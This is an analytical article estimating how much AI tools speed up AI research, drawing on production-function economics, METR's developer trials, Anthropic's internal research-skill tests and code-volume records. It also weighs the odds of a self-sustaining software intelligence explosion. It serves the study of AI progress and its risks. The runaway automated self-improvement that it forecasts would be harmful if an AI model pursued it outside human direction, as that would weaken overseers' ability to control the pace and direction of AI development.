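The uplift stays near 2.8 at other elasticities. If coding and other work are poor substitutes, people spend less time coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold increase in coding output requires a much larger speedup per hour. At an elasticity of 0.5, the required speedup is about 23x, and coding falls to 17% of the working day. If the two are good substitutes, people spend more time coding, and a modest speedup is enough. For an increase close to eightfold, the effects of the speedup and the shift in time on the uplift nearly cancel.

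The strict form of Amdahl's law can't explain the eightfold figure. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, code output could at most double. So either research is more flexible than that, or much of the new code doesn't do what the old code did.

Most of the objections concern the second possibility. AI may write longer code for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, code written with AI allowed was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long. Adjusting for Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4x and the labour uplift to 2.1. People may also write barely useful code because it is fun or because their employer counts it. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought Kwa had put too much weight on one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little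 value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. That would be a labour uplift of 1.6 on Kwa's formula.

The coding share matters just as much. At a share of one third, the same formula gives 2, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa chose one half because it was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable. It is also uncertain how much of the code is for research, since Anthropic's staff also write products, and more product code would do little for the next model. Kwa concluded that labour uplift was probably over 2, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The lower half of that range looks at least as likely as the upper half, because most of the corrections to the line count lower the figure, although any help with work other than coding would raise it.

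### Labour and compute as joint inputs

A production function describes how researchers' labour and computing power combine to produce better algorithms. The most common choice is Cobb-Douglas, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If both powers are one half and compute stays fixed, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the labour uplift, so a labour uplift of 4 doubles its speed.

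Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. A more general function, known as CES (for constant elasticity of substitution), allows other values. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, it takes a familiar form:

algorithmic speedup = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/labour uplift)

This is Amdahl's law with p equal to one half. A labour uplift of 4 now gives a speedup of 1.6, and even unlimited labour gives no more than 2. There is such a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, but not when it is 1 or higher.

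| Elasticity between labour and compute | Speedup from a labour uplift of 4 | Speedup from a labour uplift of 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 35 | none |

At a labour uplift of 4, which is more than most people claim for current systems, the elasticity makes little difference and the weights matter more. A company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its weight, so spending shares are a rough guide to the weights. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guessed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at leading labs. With compute weighted at two thirds, Cobb-Douglas turns a labour uplift of 4 into a speedup of 1.6, the same as an elasticity of 0.5 with equal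 weights. Kwa used a weight of 0.55 for labour, which turns his labour uplift of 2.83 into a speedup of 1.77.

The meaning of "an uplift of 4" also matters. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave one straightforward reading of this, that AI was as valuable to the company as having all its technical employees work four times as fast. Having four times as many employees would probably help less, because they would duplicate one another's work and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

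### Estimates of the elasticity

The main attempt to measure the elasticity produced two incompatible estimates. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's mix of research compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured compute by the number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute easy substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

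The two answers conflict because, relative to wages, operations became far cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, as the largest models grew so quickly. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending towards compute. If the price of compute is the price of an operation, they spent a larger share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper, which is how buyers treat substitutes. But if it is the price of a near-frontier experiment, they spent a larger share as it became more expensive, which suggests that nothing else can replace it.

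Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also mixed researchers with operations staff, and they inferred many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

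Both later joined a larger group of economists, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which describes the earlier findings as inconclusive. It also cites an Epoch estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption. An error in this ratio would distort the findings only if the ratio changed over the years. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

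### Whether compute is a bottleneck

The elasticity has attracted so much attention because of the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that models of this process often assume that progress depends only on thinking. If progress also depends on experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need, these models overstate the case for an explosion. Another Epoch post used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, because it lacked a good estimate for AI research, and argued that any explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

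Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, collects replies to the argument that compute would prevent an explosion. Estimates from manufacturing come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by perhaps a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments or stop failing ones early, which has no obvious equivalent in factories. Finally, the implied ceilings on the pace of software progress seem implausibly low to Davidson, since at an elasticity of 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers could only double it. This last argument rests on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and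 he admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

Davidson's more substantial reply is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that those models grow too. Davidson responds that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen considerably over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it apparently did not.

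That is good evidence against an elasticity near 0. It is weaker evidence against milder bottlenecks, because research staffs grew enormously over the same years and could have made up for some of the missing experiments. It also relies on measured algorithmic progress, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of what looks like algorithmic progress came from a few designs whose advantage grows with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats such designs as a separate compute bottleneck. If an innovation only helps at large scale, a lab needs a lot of compute to discover that it works and then more compute to benefit from it. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, likewise says the central question is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Nobody knows whether researchers found large-scale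 improvements because those are the only kind available, or because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others.

Davidson concluded that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages. He put the chance of a full explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%. The exact elasticity matters less for an acceleration threshold, because values of 0.7 and 1 give nearly the same speedup at today's levels of labour uplift. Only an elasticity below about 0.6, with equal weights, would permanently rule out a doubling of overall progress while compute stayed on its old path.

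### Diminishing returns

The production function gives the speed of algorithmic progress at the moment the extra research effort arrives. The speed then tends to fall again as ideas get harder to find. Economists summarise this with the return to research:

return to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

With a return of 1, efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose this holds at the example lab, and that its research effort, like its algorithmic efficiency, was tripling every year. AI tools then double its research effort once, on top of the normal growth. Efficiency grows 5x in the first year instead of 3x, then 3.4x in the second and 3.1x in the third. The lab remains ahead of where it would have been, by a factor approaching 2, but its rate of progress returns almost to normal. A labour uplift that rises once and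 then stops can therefore speed up progress temporarily, but sustained acceleration needs an uplift that keeps rising.

The pace of progress might keep rising by itself. If AI systems did all the research, more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. Progress would speed up if each doubling of research effort more than doubled efficiency (a return above 1), and slow down if the return were below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past data that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more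 than ten.

Published central estimates of the return run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, but most have ranges that include 1. The inputs to these estimates are weak. For example, Ho and Whitfill got the language-model figure by measuring research effort by the number of published papers, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as computer vision. They also point out that the return is lower when experiments need compute and the supply of compute is fixed. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with a two-thirds weight on compute, the return falls to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

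In Tadepalli's model, AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to learn new tasks quickly enough that the ones left to people do not limit overall progress. Neither kind of progress can replace the other. The estimated return was 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks, so efficiency looks like the more likely constraint. In simulations across the plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli does not call this a 49% chance of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training, and including it would make an explosion less likely.

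### Why the loop may not sustain itself yet

Full automation is still some way off, so Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that applies to partial automation as well. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

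If the product is more than 1, each round of improvement is proportionally larger than the last. The calculation uses 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute had all been growing about 3x a year. It bases the effect of efficiency on capability on the relationship between training compute and scores on the ECI, Epoch's capability index, which implies that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 7 points.

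Given these two values, research effort has to rise by at least 15% for every ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The group estimated the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. If the uplift grew over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, it rose about 9% per point. To meet the condition, the uplift would have had to reach nearly 12x. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

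They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures labour rather than total research effort. If labour has half the weight in research, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, which is about 4% a point. Both corrections support their conclusion.

Other assumptions weaken the finding. The required 15% depends on algorithmic progress of 3x a year, and some estimates are as high as 10x. At 6x, Epoch's estimate from December 2025, the requirement falls to about 9%, and at 10x to 7%. The 9% growth in labour uplift per point is also an average over a period in which AI tools improved greatly. If labour uplift had gone from 2 to 4 over just the last four points, the recent rate would have been 17% a point. The finding seems more likely right than wrong, but not by a wide margin.

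The loop can also strengthen for a while and then weaken, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This can happen because AI may be much better at improving some parts of a training system than others, especially parts where software can check the result. Their example is kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If a lab's kernels use 50% of what the hardware can do, they can at most become twice as efficient. A doubling equals about seven and a half months of progress at 3x a year, so a lab whose AI achieved it in a few weeks would show a sharp acceleration and then very little.

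Progress can reach an acceleration threshold without a self-sustaining loop. A company can double its rate of progress while the product is below 1, as long as its spending and staff keep growing and AI multiplies their effect. The product could also pass 1 well before the rate of progress doubles. The loop is most relevant to the last condition in Anthropic's test, that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

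### From algorithms to overall progress

Algorithms are only part of AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, the acceleration factor is a weighted average of the speedups in algorithms and in compute growth. If a is the share of baseline progress that came from algorithms, then

acceleration factor = a × algorithmic speedup + (1 − a) × compute speedup

If algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing as before, an acceleration factor of 2 requires an algorithmic speedup of 3. If algorithms had contributed 60%, roughly what Anthropic's 2025 figures imply when post-training counts as algorithmic, a speedup of 2.7 would be enough. With equal contributions but growth in compute falling from 3x to 1.7x a year, the required speedup would be about 3.5. Compute growth could also speed up, because better AI earns more revenue that can be spent on chips. Cunningham and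 colleagues include this loop in their wider model, but under Anthropic's test the doubling must come from automated research rather than more compute, so acceleration from this loop would not count.

The formula also assumes that better algorithms improve AI capabilities in all areas. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely to be limited to easily checked areas, such as programming and mathematics. In that case, a lab's AI research could speed up a great deal without meeting Anthropic's threshold for aggregate capabilities.

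The table applies the whole chain to the example lab, using equal weights throughout and assuming that compute keeps growing 3x a year. The left column shows the results if the mix of work stays the same as before AI, and the right column shows them if researchers reallocate their time with an elasticity of 1 between tasks.

| | Fixed mix of work | Reallocated work |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup, on 60% of the work | 10 | 10 |
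| Labour uplift | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Algorithmic speedup, Cobb-Douglas | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Algorithmic speedup, elasticity of 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Acceleration factor at first, Cobb-Douglas | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Acceleration factor at first, elasticity of 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Average over the first year, Cobb-Douglas | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Average over the second year, Cobb-Douglas | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The last two rows include diminishing returns, with a return to research of 1 and no further rise in labour uplift. A tenfold speedup on most of the lab's work adds 1.5 to 3 months of progress in the first year and less than one month in the second. Kwa's labour uplift of 2.83 would fall between the two columns and give an initial acceleration factor of about 1.3.

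To double the pace of progress, the labour uplift must be large enough to triple the rate of algorithmic progress. Amdahl's law then gives the minimum share of the work that AI would have to speed up, even if it did that share instantly.

| Assumption about labour and compute | Labour uplift needed | Smallest share of work AI must speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 9 | 89% |
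| Elasticity of 0.83, equal weights | 12 | 92% |
| Elasticity of 0.7, equal weights | 26 | 96% |
| Cobb-Douglas, two-thirds weight on compute | 27 | 96% |
| Elasticity of 0.5, equal weights | impossible | none is enough |

If researchers can reallocate their work, a smaller share of it has to be sped up to reach a given labour uplift. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, an uplift of 9 requires a hundredfold speedup on a little under half the work.

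Sustaining double speed for a year is harder than reaching it. Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27x in that year instead of 3x. Research effort would have to average 13 times its normal level if the return to research is 1, and nearly 6 times if the return is 2. A lab could do this only if its AI systems kept improving at research throughout the year, or if its gains came from improvements that were not yet getting harder to find.

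## Controlled experiments on AI assistance in research

The example lab's tenfold task speedup was an assumption. Measuring a real speedup requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without AI, but people rarely do the same work twice. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so researchers can attribute a difference in average time to AI.

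### METR's 2025 trial

Early trials used small exercises. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot needed 56% less time. Automatic tests checked the result, and the assistant's training data probably contained many similar programs. Studies of real work in companies found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by counting lines of code, commits or pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). AI can raise all three by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

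Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

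Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which is a task speedup of 0.84. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20%. They therefore overestimated the speedup from AI by a factor of about 1.5. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their error was mostly about AI's effect. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting time savings of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

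Screen recordings suggest that, when using AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where AI could help less.

The slowdown was measured in 16 people using models that are now long out of date, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Research code is often newer and more disposable, so AI may have helped more with it even then. The gap between felt and measured speed is more relevant today than the slowdown itself, because many later claims about AI's effect on research come from asking people how much faster they are.

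### The 2026 follow-up and its selection bias

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
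| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero effect. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data only very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) expresses more confidence that recent models cause "material acceleration". The estimates alone do not establish this acceleration, so that confidence must come largely from what developers told METR and from the likely direction of the bias.

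The bias arose because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten tasks take 80 hours without AI and 36 with it, a speedup of 2.2. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial measures only the other eight, which take 40 hours without AI and 32 with it, a speedup of 1.25. METR argues that the bias is limited because selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, but leaving out a minority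 can hide most of the effect if AI helps most on the missing tasks.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the tasks that developers did submit. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial time saving, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. This pattern fits METR's explanation, but the estimates don't cover the missing tasks, where the gains might have been enormous.

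Some task selection had already occurred in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had avoided submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 2025 slowdown may therefore have been somewhat overstated too.

METR found other problems in the follow-up. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Tasks have also become hard to time, because developers often do something else while an AI agent works. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour could record an hour for each of three tasks.

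The reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that the speedup is substantial, and Thomas Kwa cited it as one reason to think so in METR's July note. But people might also refuse to give up a tool that makes work easier without making it much faster. Several developers in the 2025 trial said that working with AI took less effort.

### Anthropic's tests of research skills

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three direct tests of the company's models on parts of AI research. None of them is a randomised trial comparing staff with and without AI.

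In the training-code test, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. It can rewrite the program, run it, time it and try again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52x faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

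This is good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising code against a clear target. The size of the multiple is less informative, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup and considers it more useful for comparing models with each other and with a person. Even the human comparison is limited, since nobody knows how far the same person would get with another week.

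A second test concerned judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

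Mythos Preview's 64% win rate overstates how often it would beat researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. If poor and strong moments were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% overall. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is also uncertain. If the 129 poor moments are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 42% to 60% for Opus 4.5 and 56% to 72% for Mythos Preview, which overlap slightly.

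The third test was a research project in AI safety. Claude agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves.

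The agents clearly got the better result, but two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. It is hard to say how many hours people would have needed to match the agents' result, because two people might have closed much more of the gap in ten weeks. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters a lot for progress at the frontier.

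Anthropic describes the project as open-ended, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents could therefore tell after each experiment whether they were making progress, which researchers working on a new question often cannot do.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that advantage. They gave AI agents the central research questions from two unpublished papers and asked authors from each paper to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model differs from its training data. The agents could search the web, but the answers were not online.

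Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits and computing power for experiments to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On a six-point scale, the researchers gave one paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted in a survey that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

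The research went wrong early. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on the detector tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining time, well over four days, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent used even half of its model credits.

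Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their setup had caused the failures. The new agent did better at finding a realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It also managed its budget badly, this time by spending too fast, and used all $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so it isn't clear how harsh the standard was. The core team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and disclosed this as a possible bias. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the public version's abilities in frontier AI research. Still,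 the authors objected mostly to basic choices of data and reasoning, which more lenient grading would not have fixed.

The result is more relevant to full automation than to labour uplift. Someone who checks an agent's work every few hours could stop it from abandoning a good idea on day one and would still save most of the engineering time. METR's November assessment of Anthropic also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Research at Anthropic had nevertheless sped up.

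### Why 52x faster code does not mean 52x faster research

The 52x figure measures how much faster the optimised program runs, though it is often misquoted as how much faster a researcher can produce it. It doesn't measure algorithmic progress either. Making a lab's real training code 52x more efficient would equal about three and a half years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, but developers have already tuned that code so heavily that no gain near that size is available.

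Suppose Claude really did make researchers 52 times as fast at optimising code, a task that used to take 5% of their time. By Amdahl's law, this alone would give a labour uplift of 1.05. The test doesn't measure AI's effect on the other 95% of their work.

Tests also tend to cover the tasks where AI is strongest. An automatic check makes a task easy to score, and it also lets an AI system try many solutions and keep the best, both in training and during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list over a dozen evaluations of AI research skills, most of which are scored automatically. They also put Anthropic's safety project in this group. Passing an automatic check can still leave work to do. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would not accept about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

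Research in a company also involves deciding which experiments to run, reviewing other people's work and combining the results into one model. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff were producing more code, and that they now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Faster coding increases both the amount of code waiting for review and the number of ideas waiting to be pursued.

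The training-code test also avoids the compute bottleneck, because its model is small enough for Claude to try many versions using little compute. In frontier research, AI might help people choose better experiments and waste fewer large training runs, but that depends on judgement, for which the evidence is much weaker.

METR's estimate for Anthropic's overall progress was far smaller. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

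### How to measure labour uplift directly

The most direct experiment would randomise whole research teams within one company. Half would keep their AI tools and half would work without them for several months, and the company would then compare how much research each group produced. A comparison of teams rather than tasks would include the time people spend on planning, meetings and review. It would also let researchers change what they work on, which a trial with fixed tasks prevents.

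In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product-development problems, with or without AI and either alone or in pairs. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it. However, the experiment compared performance on a set challenge, and it may take months to learn whether AI research was worth doing.

If AI doubles what a team can do, a frontier developer that ran the experiment for six months, taking AI away from half its teams, would lose a quarter of its research output over that period. Few companies would accept this in a close race, and some researchers might leave. METR is considering a version with individual developers, each of whom would use AI for all their tasks or none. This would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but it would probably deter even more of the people who value AI most from taking part.

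A company also has few teams to compare. Suppose it has 40, and a typical team's output differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6 for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI doubles output, the experiment would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.7. With only ten teams, the interval would be about 1.1 to 3.7. These figures assume the company can measure research output accurately. Code and papers are easy to count but poor measures of it, and expert graders could probably guess which teams had used AI.

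The teams would also affect one another. Teams without AI would benefit from discoveries and shared tools produced by teams with it, which would make the measured effect too small. But they might also have to work in a codebase written largely by AI that nobody fully understands. They would then be slower than a team that had never had AI, and the measured effect would be too large.

Limited computing power also makes labour uplift hard to measure. If every team has the same amount, a team with AI may have more ideas than it can test, and the experiment will measure something closer to algorithmic speedup than labour uplift. To separate the two, the company could give some teams extra staff instead of AI. If teams with AI produced as much as teams with twice the staff and the same computing power, the labour uplift would be about 2.

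A less disruptive design would give a new model to randomly chosen teams a month or two before the rest, who would keep using the old one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people should object. The company would learn only how much the new model adds to the old one, and a short delay might miss benefits that take time to appear. But Cunningham and colleagues needed that increment to judge whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, and they had to estimate it from employees' own reports.

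## Work records and staff surveys from inside AI companies

AI companies keep records of code, experiments and AI use, and they can ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this material in 2026. It covers real research rather than test tasks, which is a big advantage over most experiments, but it has no control group, and companies are unlikely to create one by taking AI away from half their research teams. A July note by METR (2026) distinguishes evidence that AI contributes to the inputs of research from evidence that AI capabilities are improving faster, and nearly everything the companies count is evidence about inputs.

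### Code merged at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

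If a programmer has Claude write everything but spends as long checking the code as typing it would have taken, Claude's share of the code is 100% and there is no speedup. The volume of code is more informative. According to Thomas Kwa's note for METR, code merged per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The biggest jump came when staff were using Claude Mythos Preview internally.

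If each person merges 8 times as much code as before AI, and at most 20% of it is not attributed to Claude, that 20% alone is up to 1.6 times each person's old output. People are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, so much of this code is probably also Claude's, or automatically generated.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa's estimate of labour uplift, about 2.5, already allows for some of the reasons it is too high. Another reason is that some of the new code is for work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would be very unlikely to have spent that long on those errors, so the fixes did not save it four years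 of work.

Anthropic also uses another copy of Claude to judge how often Claude Code succeeds. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The rate could rise because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because busy staff catch fewer of them. Many employees think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, but Wiblin points out that this is based on staff impressions.

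### From more code to more software

Code volume has also risen outside AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. Few people would claim that the output of useful software has grown as much.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. On a logarithmic scale, releases rose about a quarter as much as coding activity. If the same ratio held between Anthropic's code and its finished research, the eightfold rise in code would correspond to about a 1.7-fold rise in research.

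The comparison is rough because 180% is the top of the range and a release may contain more than it used to. Downloads also depend on how much new software people want, which programmers cannot change by working faster. In AI research, the equivalent of a download is an improvement that ends up in the next model, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a count of those.

### How the R&D Automation Index works

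On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure that covers more than code. It uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI would work with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from start to finish from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would include identifying a problem, deciding what work to do, and developing, testing and deploying a solution.

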